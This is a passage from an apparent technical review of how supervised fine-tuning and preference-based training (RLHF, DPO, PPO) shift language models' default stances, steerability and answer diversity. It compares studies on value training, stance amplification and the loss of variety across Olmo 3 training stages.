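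Figures such as 88% and 99.9999% therefore describe the optimum, which a real run may not reach. A run that stops early will usually narrow the answers less than the formula implies. It could also narrow them more, either because a single label per comparison makes a split opinion look unanimous or because the rich-get-richer dynamic has broken a tie that the optimum would have kept. The formula is most useful for predicting the direction of change. Answers should narrow further as β falls, the model should favour the majority's choice by a wider margin than the raters did, and the starting model's favourites should persist where answers earn equal reward. Researchers can test each prediction by training copies of one model on different preferences.

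## Controlled experiments on which answer becomes the default

Two studies that trained copies of the same models on different data seem to disagree about preference-based training. Bhatia and colleagues sorted answers to contested questions into supporting, neutral and opposing, and concluded that SFT sets a model's stances and preference-based training rarely changes them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that SFT, RLHF and DPO can each push a model almost entirely onto one side of a disagreement. Most of the conflict comes from large differences in the studies' preference data.

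### SFT sets the first stance

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. They measured each model's stances at regular intervals. For each topic, they report how much the share of each stance changed over a training stage and how soon it came close to its highest or lowest value.

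Training Llama-3-3B on either WildChat or Alpaca changed its answers about immigration, although neither dataset was compiled to teach opinions. On WildChat, the share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. On Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point, while the supportive share rose by 15 points. These changes matched the most common stance among the training examples that resembled the test questions, which was neutral in WildChat (72.3%) and supportive in Alpaca (67%).

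The researchers examined 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that becomes neutral by training on WildChat is therefore largely learning to refuse, as GPT-3.5 did.

The size of the first jump is a little uncertain because base models don't reliably answer questions. The researchers added "Response:" to each prompt to encourage an answer, but some of the early change may still come from the model learning to answer at all. That learning can't explain why the two datasets produced different stances, since both runs began with the same model.

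### Ordinary preference data moves stances less

The researchers then trained their SFT models further on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

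They describe the resulting change as minimal to none. Their figures for UltraFeedback give the change in the share of supporting, neutral and opposing answers, in that order:

| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
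| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

All of these changes are smaller than the 0.38 from WildChat, but the larger ones are too big to call "minimal". SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. On immigration it raised support by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did. Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine cases, so even ordinary preference data moved the default somewhat, mostly from neutrality towards support.

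Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the content of the preference pairs. They estimated the stance of both answers in each relevant pair and found that in most pairs the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance but differed in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about immigration favour it, a preference for the clearer one gives the model no direct signal about which stance to take. The model's stance can still shift if a stance tends to accompany a feature that raters like. For instance, raters may find answers that commit to a view more helpful than hedged ones, which would fit the fall in neutral answers.

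### Widening the gap between the paired answers

To test this explanation, the researchers built preference data in which the stances did differ. They took prompts on their 11 topics from the two public datasets and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. This gave 9,453 pairs. They labeled the same pairs in two ways, with the supporting answer always chosen in one version and the opposing answer always chosen in the other.

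The averages below come from their figures for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat, taken over all 11 topics:

| Algorithm | Rise in support when supporting answers win | Rise in opposition when opposing answers win |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |

DPO shifted the model's answers on abortion from mostly neutral to mostly supportive or mostly opposed, depending on the preference labels. The share of supportive answers rose by 84 percentage points under one set of labels, and the share of opposed answers rose by 90 points when the labels were reversed. Neutral answers fell by about 86 points, so they must have made up at least about 86% of the model's answers before DPO.

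Bhatia and colleagues interpret DPO as amplifying stances that SFT already favours and moving the model only part of the way towards others. The immigration results fit this interpretation, with support rising by 0.53 in one direction and opposition by 0.46 in the other. The Qwen3-4B results also fit, with average rises of 0.44 for support and 0.23 for opposition. The Llama-3-3B results don't, because opposition rose on average at least as much as support.

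PPO's near-total lack of movement is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the KL penalty, and a smaller β did produce larger changes. However, they ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as the one they used for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so some of the apparent difference between algorithms may reflect how far each run was able to go. (They also report that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to its starting model, the reverse of the usual effect, which makes that part of their results hard to use.)

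The results also depended on the SFT dataset. After SFT on Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO on the opposing labels raised opposition by 0.36 on average, and by 0.54 on economic policy. It moved the model further than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The paper prints identical changes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B in this condition, probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe. If the figures are correct for either model, PPO doesn't generally preserve the stances from SFT.

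A plausible reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model generates. The WildChat model rarely took a side, so PPO had few opposing answers to reinforce. DPO trains on the opposing answers in the dataset, however unlikely the model was to generate them.

### Training towards one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus group loyalty. For example, a question about comfort with uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students reviewed them.

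For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 runs per model and method. In the standard runs, the answer from the chosen side was always the target in SFT and always won the comparison in DPO and RLHF. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They call the starting models "base", but GPT-4.1 mini is a finished chatbot, and Llama-3.1 already followed instructions well. The experiments therefore measure the effect of further training on models that may already have learned preferences.

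Each dimension had two runs that trained the model toward opposite sides, so the starting model picked the trained side 50% of the time on average. After three passes through the SFT data, Llama-3.1 picked the trained side on 100% of unseen questions in all 12 runs, including those where it had started out favouring the other side.

DPO also produced a nearly complete shift at every β the researchers tried, from 2 down to 0.05. They ran each configuration once, so they couldn't measure variation between runs, but the results agreed across six dimensions and three model families, which makes them unlikely to be due to chance.

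### How far a trained preference spreads

Training left out two subject areas, work and family, but the trained Llama-3.1 models still chose the side they had been trained to favour on 99% of the questions in each. A model that had learned to favour personal choice in education or leisure also favoured it in questions about careers and relatives, so it had learned more than answers to particular questions.

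The preference also carried over to written answers, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues removed the options, asked for a few sentences, and had GPT-5.6-Luna rate each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side. SFT moved the average from 4.00 to 5.54 within the first 48 of roughly 1,400 updates, and to 6.09 by the end. This shift is large, but less complete than the multiple-choice figure of 100% would suggest. The written result depends on one AI judge and one sampled answer per question, while the multiple-choice result is calculated directly from the model's probabilities.

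Training on survey questions produced a similar but weaker effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on questions where the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, chose different answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100%. On questions the training data didn't cover, the models moved towards the group that dominated the data, but less than on covered questions. The shift levelled off once more than about 70% of the examples gave one group's answer. Political opinions are probably less correlated with each other than answers to CDEval's questions, which were written to express a few fixed values.

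Liu and colleagues also found that a preference can pass to another model through data that never mention it. They had models with opposite leanings answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning, then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models leaned the same way as their teachers.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer Southern teams. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies moved well away from the original model's political answers, but their answers were usually similar, with no clear lean either way. Some of the movement may therefore come from narrow fine-tuning itself and not from the preference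 it teaches. The paired design in CDEval guards against confusing these two effects, since the two copies in each pair ended on opposite sides.

### Weaker penalties and divided raters

In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues varied the KL penalty and the consistency of the labels. For two further sets of runs, they reversed the label on a randomly chosen 25% or 45% of training questions before training the reward model. The table gives the share of unseen questions on which Llama-3.1 then picked the trained side:

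| Labels favouring the trained side | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

With unanimous labels, the figure rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02, then stayed between 86% and 96% at smaller values. Under the strongest penalties, the model mostly kept its original default answer, regardless of which answer the labels rewarded. This is consistent with the closed-form optimum, in which a typical reward gap of around 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by 4.5 at β = 0.2 but by more than three million at β = 0.02.

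The row for 75% shows a different kind of amplification. Each question had only one label, so the disagreement was spread across questions. The reward model learned the general pattern and scored the majority's side higher on 83% to 100% of unseen questions, depending on the dimension. The minority labels had lost most of their influence before reinforcement learning began, and the language model received nearly the same signal as it would have from unanimous raters.

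With a 55% majority, the reward models were much less consistent and favoured the majority's side on only about two thirds of questions. The language model ended up close to that figure, at 70%. It may have consistently given the answer the reward model favoured on each question, while the side the reward model favoured changed from question to question. An overall split of 70/30 therefore doesn't mean that the model would give varied answers to any one question.

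These experiments measure the effect of a weaker penalty in an unusual setting. Dierking and colleagues calculated the reward and the penalty over only the two listed answers, whereas standard RLHF samples whole answers. The penalty therefore did not limit changes to the rest of the model's output. At β = 0.1, the finished models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, compared with more than 90% before training, and the judge rejected 31% of their written answers as malformed. The multiple-choice figures thus compare the probabilities of two letters that the model had become unlikely to output. The trend in written answers is better evidence of the effect of a weaker penalty, with the average rating rising from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 6.16 at β = 0.001.

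SFT can also amplify a majority. Its theoretical optimum copies the proportions in the data, but Liu and colleagues found that SFT alone produced models that leaned further towards the majority group than their training examples did. DPO after balanced SFT had the same effect. Training that ended with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, amplified the majority least. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used the models' full probabilities instead of counting only each model's top answer, and when they started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models. The pattern was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

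### Losing the other side

A strong default would matter less if users could easily override it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by describing one side as a principle and telling the model to follow it without exception. They counted a question as steerable only if the model picked each side's answer when told to follow that side. A model that always picks the same side scores zero, and one that picks at random scores 25%.

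Before SFT, steering Llama-3.1 worked 88% of the time. The rate fell to 27% after 48 updates and to 0.9% by the end. The drop was as large on work and family questions as on unseen questions from familiar areas. When steering failed, the model chose the trained side regardless of the instruction.

With DPO, a model's default can shift almost completely while the model remains steerable. At β = 2, GPT-4.1 mini almost always defaulted to the trained side, yet its steerability stayed above 80%. At β = 0.05, the default was about as one-sided, but steerability fell below 25%.

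Training reduced steerability less in written answers than in multiple-choice answers. After 1,314 updates of SFT, Llama-3.1's multiple-choice steerability was 0.7%. When the researchers removed the options and told it to argue for the untrained side, its answers scored 4.89 out of 7 for that side, down from 6.28 before training. On average, it still argued for the side it was told to take, but less strongly.

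To find out why steering failed, the researchers asked the models which of two answers matched a description of one side, making clear that the question wasn't about their own preference. A model that can recognize the right answer but doesn't give it when instructed should pass this test, but the models mostly failed. Recognition fell from 76% to 11% during SFT of Llama-3.1, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

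They then trained the finished SFT models on recognition questions alone, with the correct answer sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. On average, recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still picked their originally trained side by default on 90% of questions. Steerability in written answers also recovered, to slightly above its level before any training. There were some exceptions. The run trained towards short-term goals kept its default on only 35% of questions, and another produced valid written answers only 21% of the time.

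The repair shows that developers can restore much of the lost steerability without giving up the default. It is less clear that the model had forgotten what the other side believes. A model that has learned to pick the same side in every two-option question will also fail the recognition test, because that test uses the same two options. Training on recognition questions breaks this habit, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of these questions closely resembles the steering instructions. The model could also still argue the other side in writing, which suggests that it had kept some of the knowledge.

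A smaller test on political survey questions further complicates the link between recognition and steerability. The starting model already took the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of unseen questions, and its recognition was only 13%. After SFT towards one political group or the other, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%. Practice at telling the two sides apart seems to help steerability, but steerability can decline even when recognition improves.

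Liu and colleagues found a similar resistance in models they had trained from base models. They told each model to disregard earlier instructions and pick the answer of the group it didn't favour. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after both stages changed their answer on 58% of the questions where they had given their own group's answer. The figure was 14% for models that leaned Democratic after both stages and 2% for those that leaned Republican. These models had little practice in following instructions, so the low figures alone are weak evidence of resistance, but the gap between neutral and one-sided models is informative.

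### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ mainly in how the chosen answer differed from the rejected one. In UltraFeedback, the two usually shared a stance, so training provided little information about stance and the default moved modestly. In CDEval, the two always took opposite sides, and the default moved almost completely. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with opposite stances, their own DPO runs produced shifts of up to 0.90. The same reasoning applies to SFT, which has no rejected answers. Models trained on WildChat or Alpaca adopted that dataset's mix of stances.

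The content of the training signal therefore matters more than whether the method is SFT or preference-based training, because it largely determines which way the default moves. The method still affects how far it moves, as do the learning rate, the KL penalty and the starting model. PPO barely moved the WildChat model even with opposed pairs, whereas the RLHF runs on CDEval moved Llama-3.1 a long way. The training calculation in the CDEval runs always included both answers, even if the model rarely wrote the unfavoured one.

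SFT and DPO also differ in how much of an earlier preference they remove. Liu and colleagues used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, then trained them again. A second round of SFT on balanced answers brought all of them close to even. DPO on balanced data left them near their original leaning, and the most one-sided copies returned to the middle only when the opposing group clearly dominated the data. This supports part of Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion, because it shows that a stance learned through SFT can survive later preference-based training even when the preference pairs do concern that stance.

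### Choosing the default directly

If ordinary preference data can move a stance by accident, developers might prefer to set the mix of stances themselves. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's answers that take each stance, $q$ is the mix the developer wants, and λ sets how strongly training enforces it. They prove that the optimum leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each stance as RLHF would have them and changes only how often each stance appears:

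$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \beta}$$

A 55% majority becomes an 88% default at β = 0.1. If the developer wants an even split, the optimum falls to 73% with λ at 0.1 and to 55% with λ at 1.

In a first test, a Llama-3 model was rewarded for favouring achievement and status, and given a target mix for its views on hierarchy. Its default for achievement rose from 43% to 97%. On hierarchy, the KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. For a second pair of dimensions, the divergence fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because the reward and the target pulled some answers in opposite directions.

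The implementation matches the mix of views across all relevant questions combined, so a model could meet a target of an even split while giving only one view on each question. The same AI judge scored answers during both training and evaluation, so the model may have learned that judge's idea of a balanced mix.

### From single values to full training

Each of these experiments isolates a simple signal, usually one side of one disagreement. Developers train released models on many kinds of data at once, and a preference about hierarchy may compete with others about politeness, accuracy or length. The experiments therefore show how a method can change a default, but not how much of a particular chatbot's default came from its preference-based training.

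Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining. The researchers tested both sets of models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that offers a chance to cheat. They also ran them on 50,000 prompts from real users. The results were very similar, which suggests that the later training stages contributed little to these behaviours. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. Because the tests concern safety, they also don't establish where Gemini's stances on contested questions come from.

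Even when developers trace a behaviour to SFT, the examples responsible can be hard to find. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, by the same team at Google DeepMind, reports that removing SFT examples with an unwanted trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about the date, often works surprisingly poorly. One possible explanation is that examples can pass on a trait they don't visibly display, as when political leanings transferred through mathematics answers.

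## Experiments that track the variety of answers stage by stage

The stance experiments mostly tracked which answer a model favours. Researchers measure how far the other answers disappear by giving a model the same prompt many times after each stage of training and comparing the answers with one another.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison that later work builds on, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. They tested how well each model handled inputs unlike its training data and how varied its answers were. RLHF generalised better than SFT. In summarisation, it also gave less varied answers, both when repeating one prompt and across different prompts. In instruction following, they found no meaningful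 difference in variety.

That comparison shows what RLHF did to a model that had already been through SFT, but not how much variety SFT had removed. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured a series of models after each training stage. They separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. A model can have one kind of variety without the other. It may give similar probabilities to "big" and "large" yet always offer the same advice. It may also be nearly certain of every token except one that determines which of two opposite answers it gives.

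By 2026, researchers had attributed the loss of variety to DPO in storytelling, the reward step in creative tasks, and SFT in reasoning. Each result came from particular models trained on particular data, so it was hard to separate the effects of the training method from those of the data.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues used the published versions of Olmo 3 to look for the stage at which variety disappears. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. The Think line reasons before it answers and the Instruct line answers directly, and both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six further models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 15 tasks range from school mathematics to stories and contested questions. The researchers removed the written-out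 reasoning and measured variety only in the final answers.

On average, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The corresponding losses for Instruct were 38%, 23% and 5%. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage:

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | RL-Zero |
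|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% | 62% | 39% | 34% | 93% |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 25% | 22% | 22% | 35% | 24% | 22% | 95% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 44% | 38% | 37% | 51% | 42% | 37% | 100% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 30% | 21% | 33% | 80% | 27% | 26% | 71% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 30% | 30% | 61% | 82% | 45% | 95% |

Another of their measures, which estimates how many really different answers a set of 16 contains, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models. Sampling settings explain little of this drop. The comparison used a temperature of 0.6, but the base model's answers were slightly more varied at its recommended temperature of 1.0, so the measured losses are, if anything, too small.

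Olmo 3's developers started the Instruct line's SFT from the Think model that had just finished SFT, not from the base model, so the two SFT columns don't simply compare two datasets. Diversity in the Instruct line therefore fell from 100% to 38% after the first round of SFT, rose to 62% after the second, and then fell to 39% and 34%. The second round raised diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks, although the rise on code generation (HumanEval) was negligible.

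So SFT doesn't always reduce the variety of a model's answers, though the reason for the recovery is less certain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the data, because two models wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. But the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. The researchers also acknowledge that any retraining might restore some variety to a model that has just lost it. The 38% loss doesn't show how much variety the base model would have lost if it had been trained directly on the Instruct data.

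The results also differed between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced variety by 53 percentage points on news summaries and 63 on predicting a program's output, but by only 11 on contested questions, 9 on stories and 2 on WildBench, a set of requests from real users. For open-ended prompts, most of the narrowing in both lines had happened by the end of SFT.

RL-Zero's 93% should also be read cautiously. Rewarding correct mathematics does not reward a model for changing how it writes stories, and a judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time. Where RL-Zero's answers did change, they could become much less varied. On Alpaca's everyday instructions, the version trained on general tasks won 77% of comparisons with the base model, and its semantic diversity fell by half, from 0.319 to 0.155, close to the finished Think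 model's 0.146. The rewards were also mostly verifiable, so the 93% does not estimate what RLHF would do to a base model.

### Different words for the same answer

The Olmo 3 answers converged in meaning but not in wording. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording by counting the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the 16 answers and adjusting for length. On story prompts, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

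The training objectives may explain this. If millions of SFT examples have similar content but phrase it in many ways, a model that matches them will also produce similar content in varied phrasings, and a later reward that scores those phrasings equally does not necessarily change that. Part of the rise may also come from the measure, because base models tend to repeat themselves, and a repetitive text contains few distinct sequences even if it is nothing like the other 15 texts.

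Answers to contested questions can be similar in meaning but take different stances. The researchers' contradiction score is near 0 when the answers all imply one another, 1 when they are neutral, and above 1 when they contradict one another more than they agree. On PRISM, the score was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. These changes are small compared with a 78% fall in semantic diversity. The Think model's answers still contradicted one another across samples, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected different views or incoherence. Their results show that the answers became more alike, but don't identify which opinions disappeared.

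Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their tests, preference tuning reduced variety of form but preserved variety of meaning. They adjusted for quality, which can reverse a comparison. For example, if a base model produces 16 different answers but 14 are useless, a tuned model with five different answers, all good, counts as more varied.

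### Lost errors and lost correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to distinguish removing errors from narrowing the range of good answers. They measured semantic diversity across all 16 answers and then across only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, diversity would fall across all the answers but stay the same across the correct ones.

On GSM8K, diversity across all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model. Across correct answers alone, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the drop remains when wrong answers are excluded. On HumanEval, where models write short programs, about nine tenths of the overall drop came, by contrast, from eliminating wrong answers. The base model's answers had a diversity of 0.411, but most of them were wrong. Diversity among correct programs fell only from 0.123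 in the base model to 0.091 in the finished Instruct model.

On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, the researchers attribute 83% of the drop to real narrowing. They put the share at 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (another programming test) and less than 10% on HumanEval. The same calculation applied to the two finished models alone gives mostly higher shares: above 90% on IFEval, 60% to 71% in mathematics and 62% to 65% on MBPP. Either way, the removal of errors explains most of the drop on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval.

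The method may understate how much the variety of correct answers narrows. A prompt counts only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. For a weak base model, that leaves mostly easy problems, which may have only one obvious solution. Comparing each model's correct answers on the same problems would avoid this bias.

The lost variety is useful when a model answers the same problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt but 80% by majority vote over 16. The Think model got about 93% either way, since 16 nearly identical answers provide little more information than one. The base model also solved 95% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Much of the improvement on this test therefore came from training the model to solve nearly every time the problems it could already solve sometimes.

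Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so no such split is possible for them. In both finished lines, the judge model preferred the stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the loss of variety came with better writing. But a poor story isn't wrong in the way a failed program is, and one good story doesn't make the others redundant.

### Answering without the reasoning

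The Think line might have narrowed because its reasoning leads every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models an empty reasoning block, so they had to answer at once. If the reasoning were responsible, the variety of answers should have returned.

On most tasks, preventing the models from writing out their reasoning did not make their answers much more varied. Semantic diversity rose from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM. Accuracy fell sharply, from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 51% to 20% in geometry. The models had learned in SFT to produce similar final answers, and that tendency is in their parameters, so it remains when they don't write out their reasoning. The Instruct models, which never write out their reasoning, gave about as narrow a range of answers.

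The researchers conclude that removing the reasoning never restores variety, but their own figures for summarisation don't fit this:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, nearly all of the base model's variety came back, but quality fell. The judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference 13% of the time on Reddit posts, down from 38%, and 50% of the time on CNN/DailyMail, down from 98%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from bad summaries. The test was also unlike anything the Think models had trained for, so it is only a rough guide to how they would answer if they had learned to do without reasoning.

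### Changing the method, then the data

The Olmo 3 lines differ in too many ways to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. An earlier experiment by the same group changes fewer things at a time. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For Llama-3.1-8B, they measured variety across 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, at a temperature of 1.0.

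Among models trained only on Reddit data, those that stopped at SFT had the highest semantic diversity. Further preference-based training lowered it to 0.23 with DPO and 0.32 with ORPO, which adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the SFT loss. PPO and GRPO scored about 0.10 higher than those two. Kirk and colleagues also found less variety after the preference stage than after SFT.

The ranking among preference methods is less certain. The researchers suggest that PPO and GRPO preserve variety because the model explores during training. However, a judge model rated the PPO model's Reddit summaries better than the reference only 44% of the time, compared with 60% for SFT alone and 90% for DPO. PPO may have kept more variety partly because its training was less effective.

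The researchers then had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write new summaries of the news articles. SFT used these as targets, and the preference methods treated them as chosen and the original human summaries as rejected. Semantic diversity fell to 0.06 or 0.07 across the methods that train on a fixed dataset, compared with 0.30 after SFT on a mixture of human-written Reddit and news summaries. The wording also became more uniform, as the score for distinct sequences fell from about 0.86 to 0.51.

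This effect of the data is larger than the differences between the preference methods. The summaries also got better by the judge's standard. On news, SFT on the larger model's targets won 83% of comparisons, compared with 57% for SFT on the human mixture. A developer who looked only at win rates would choose the narrower model. Training on a tenth of the synthetic data gave nearly the same win rates, so a fairly small set of one model's answers can pass on its style.

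### How many sources, and how different

SFT on the answers of one narrow teacher model copies that narrowness. Adding a second teacher helps only as far as its answers differ.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the effect of the number of sources more directly by fine-tuning models on synthetic data of varying origin. Data from diverse sources reduced the collapse in the variety of the models' output. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' explanation of the Olmo 3 results and their advice to avoid relying on one or two teachers.

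Counting models is a crude measure of variety, though. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 count as three sources, but they come from one company, and their defaults may be closer to one another than those of two unrelated models. None of these experiments shows how many sources are enough or how to measure in advance how much variety a new one would add.

### Targets written by people

If narrow targets produce narrow models, SFT on answers from many people should restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with opinion surveys, where the human distribution is known. They measured the chance that two independent answers agree. For a distribution $p$ over possible answers $a$, this is

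$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

They divided the model's figure by the human figure. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices.

The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on answers from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Before this training, three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had one close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. This also held for respondents whose answers the researchers had kept out of training.

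SFT also made overly varied models less varied. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on human-written programs and compared how much the programs varied in structure. Before fine-tuning, the programs from both Qwen models varied more than the human-written ones, while those from both Gemma models varied less. All four models moved towards the human level.

Small datasets could make matters worse. Early in training on one of the American surveys, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.2 before coming back down. The researchers explain such errors with an identity. Suppose $q$ is the distribution of a model fitted to a random sample of human answers, and $b$ is the average error over many such fits. Then

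$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance of } q + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

The first two terms are never negative, so they push towards too much agreement. For example, if people split 50/50 between two answers, small samples might produce one model at 70/30 and another at 30/70. The models are right on average, but two answers drawn from the same model agree 58% of the time instead of 50%. The last term can be positive or negative. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people favour, and it can then leave the model too varied overall.

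A second result explains why more data helps:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The divergence on the right is the amount by which the SFT loss exceeds its minimum. As the loss approaches that minimum, the model's rate of agreement has to approach the human rate. The guarantee is useful for a survey question with five options. For long texts the divergence can easily exceed 1, and the inequality is then true of any model, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

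In SFT, a difference in variety between the model's answers and its training targets is an error that more data can reduce. But when β is small, the optimum of preference-based training is itself narrow, so more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the narrowing.

In the survey experiment, each prompt described a demographic group and the model had to answer as a member of it, so the results don't quite measure default answers. The ratio also measures only narrowing, not whether the model favours the same answers as the people do.

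### A harder test with teachers' work

Human targets helped much less when the answers were open-ended. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied how models write mathematics problems and comment on pupils' essays. The human text for comparison was 1,477 problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. They trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on about half the curriculum units and writing assignments and tested them on the rest. SFT used the human text as the target, while DPO used it as the chosen answer and a model's own attempt as the rejected one.

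SFT reduced the average similarity in meaning between outputs by 21% and DPO by 16%, but the SFT outputs were still 30% more alike than the human ones, and the DPO outputs 38% more. Results varied, and on essay feedback Qwen's outputs after SFT were almost exactly as similar in meaning as the human ones (0.249 against 0.246). But the SFT models repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did, and they relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

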